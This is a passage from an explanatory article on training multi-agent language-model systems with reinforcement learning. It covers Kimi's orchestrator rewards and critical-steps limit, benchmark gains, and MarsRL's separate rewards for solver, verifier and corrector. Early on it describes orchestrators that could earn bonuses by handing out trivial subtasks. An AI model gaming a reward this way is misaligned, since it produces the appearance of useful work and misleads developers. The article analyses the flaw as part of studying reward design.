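| Creates ten sub-agents with trivial tasks, all finished | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Divides the work well, eight of ten subtasks finished | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.60 |

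The second bonus is only a partial fix. It widens the reward gap between finished and unfinished work, but it is the same whether a subtask is useful or trivial. In this example, handing out trivial tasks still earns more reward than working alone until the bonuses fade, and agents that learn to do this may continue afterward.

### Counting only the longest branch

The Kimi Team also limited how long the orchestrator could take. They counted critical steps, which measure the time a task needs when sub-agents work side by side:

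Critical steps = Σ (S_main + maxᵢ S_sub,ᵢ), summed over the stages of the episode.

S_main is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in a stage, usually 1, and S_sub,ᵢ is the number that sub-agent *i* takes. If three sub-agents need 10, 12 and 40 steps, the stage counts as 1 + 40 = 41 steps. If the orchestrator splits the 40-step subtask into two of 20 steps, the stage counts as 21 steps, although the total work is the same.

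The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes this measure as a penalty on false parallelism, but the formula is milder. Adding ten useless sub-agents that take five steps each would leave the figure of 41 unchanged, so the orchestrator would neither gain nor lose from them.

The training tasks also encoded domain knowledge, as in a curriculum. The Kimi Team wrote prompts that were hard to complete one step at a time within the limits, such as searches across many independent sources. The prompts contained no instruction to work in parallel, but they made parallel work the better strategy.

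### Reported speed and accuracy

The Kimi Team used three benchmarks to compare the swarm with the same model working alone. BrowseComp tests difficult web research. WideSearch tests how well a system collects many items, and its score (item F1) falls for both missing and wrong items. The third benchmark is Moonshot's own.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
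| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| In-house Swarm Bench | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent, and its lead grew as the target score rose from 30% to 70%. These times don't measure total computation, which can be higher for a swarm even when it finishes sooner.

Part of the gain in accuracy comes from how the agents manage context. A single agent fills its context window on a long task, while each sub-agent keeps its own context and returns only its results. When the single agent could discard its history on BrowseComp, its score rose from 60.6% to 74.9%, reducing the swarm's lead from 17.8 points to 3.5. On WideSearch, according to Kimi's announcement, the single agent could not discard its history, and a task that exceeded its context limit counted as a failure.

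More importantly for reward design, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bonuses, because it only tests whether a swarm beats one agent. Isolating that effect would take two more training runs with the same prompts and step limits, one with only the task reward and one that adds the bonus for creating sub-agents but not the one for finished subtasks. The Kimi Team show that accuracy and the number of parallel sub-agents rose together during training. This could happen because delegation helps, but a bonus for creating sub-agents would also raise their number directly. Without the two extra runs, the prompts and step limit alone might explain why the model learned to delegate.

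### Later versions and other products

Moonshot used PARL again for its next model, K2.6, which supports up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps according to Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*. The help page Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* compares the design to training the coach and leaving the players as they are, and lists the same three parts of the reward. The larger numbers describe the product's capacity and give no new evidence about the reward.

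Kimi's website also offers a swarm mode with K3, the model that followed in July 2026. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports a further version in October. The swarm mode doesn't establish that Moonshot trained the K3 models on the same reward.

Other companies sell systems in which one model directs several, but outsiders can infer little about a product's training from its features. In the collection of systems that the survey published in May 2026, K2.5 is the only industrial one whose developers explicitly disclose that they trained the orchestrator with reinforcement learning. The survey lists Anthropic's Claude Code, which lets users create sub-agents, as evidence of delegation but not of such training. Its public evidence on shaped rewards in commercial teams of language models therefore comes from one developer, and it notes that outsiders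 cannot reproduce the details of Kimi's training and ablations.

### Separate rewards for solver, verifier and corrector

In *MarsRL*, Liu, Du and colleagues at Tencent (2025) used one language model in three roles to solve mathematics problems and trained all three, whereas Kimi's sub-agents were frozen. The solver writes a solution, the verifier looks for errors, and the corrector revises the solution if the verifier reports any. The verifier and corrector repeat these steps until the verifier reports no errors or the process reaches its limit.

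Liu and colleagues argue that a single reward for the final answer would often teach the verifier the wrong lesson. Suppose the solver is right, the verifier reports an error that isn't there, and the corrector still ends with the right answer:

| Role | What it did | Shared reward | Separate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | gave the right answer | positive | positive |
| Verifier | reported a false error | positive | negative |
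| Corrector | gave the right answer again | positive | positive |

In MarsRL, the solver and corrector earn reward when their answers match a reference answer, and the verifier earns reward when its judgment of an answer as right or wrong agrees with that comparison. Unlike a difference reward, this scheme needs no counterfactual, but it does need a way to mark each role's work, which mathematics problems with known answers provide. It is harder to apply to Kimi's swarm because the subtasks an orchestrator improvises usually have no answer key. The marking is also coarse, since a verifier that rejects a wrong solution for a mistaken reason earns the full reward while giving the corrector bad advice.

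The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two sets of competition problems, averaged over 32 attempts. "System" means all three roles together.

| Training | AIME 2025, solver / system | BeyondAIME, solver / system |
|---|---|---|
| None of the MarsRL training | 86.5 / 85.6 | 64.9 / 63.3 |
| Solver only | 89.5 / 90.8 | 67.3 / 66.0 |
| Verifier and corrector only | 90.4 / 91.7 | 69.0 / 71.1 |
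| All three | 91.1 / 93.3 | 70.2 / 73.8 |

Before training, adding the verifier and corrector made the results slightly worse. After training, they improved the results and also improved other models' answers, raising DeepSeek V3.1 from 86.2% to 91.2% on AIME 2025. Training only the verifier and corrector improved the solver more than training the solver itself did. This is possible because the roles share one model, and Liu and colleagues suggest that training it to check answers made its reasoning longer and deeper.

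These controls are more informative than those in most large projects. They vary which roles learn, and another test varied which solutions and error reports the later roles practised on. But all of them kept the rewards separate, and none trained all three roles on one shared reward. The results therefore support joint training but don't test the argument about misleading credit. That argument is still plausible, given how much credit allocation mattered in the wildfire and kitchen experiments.

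### Controls that a large project can afford

Repeating a full training run without its extra rewards often takes too much time and computation. Rerun, a retraining of OpenAI Five, took two months and about a fifth of the original's computation. Shorter runs at a smaller scale need far less, and were enough to show that the lane assignments added little.

Short runs can also mislead, because the best reward may change as a team improves. A developer who had compared values of team spirit only up to a rating of 125 would have chosen 0, although 0.5 was ahead by the time the rating reached 150. One remedy is to branch from a trained team at several stages and continue training with and without the extra reward. Berner and colleagues used this method when they restarted a skilled team with different time horizons, and found that longer horizons raised its win rate. The same procedure could show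 whether a late-stage team still benefits from rewards for gold or finished subtasks, but not whether the team would have reached that stage without them.
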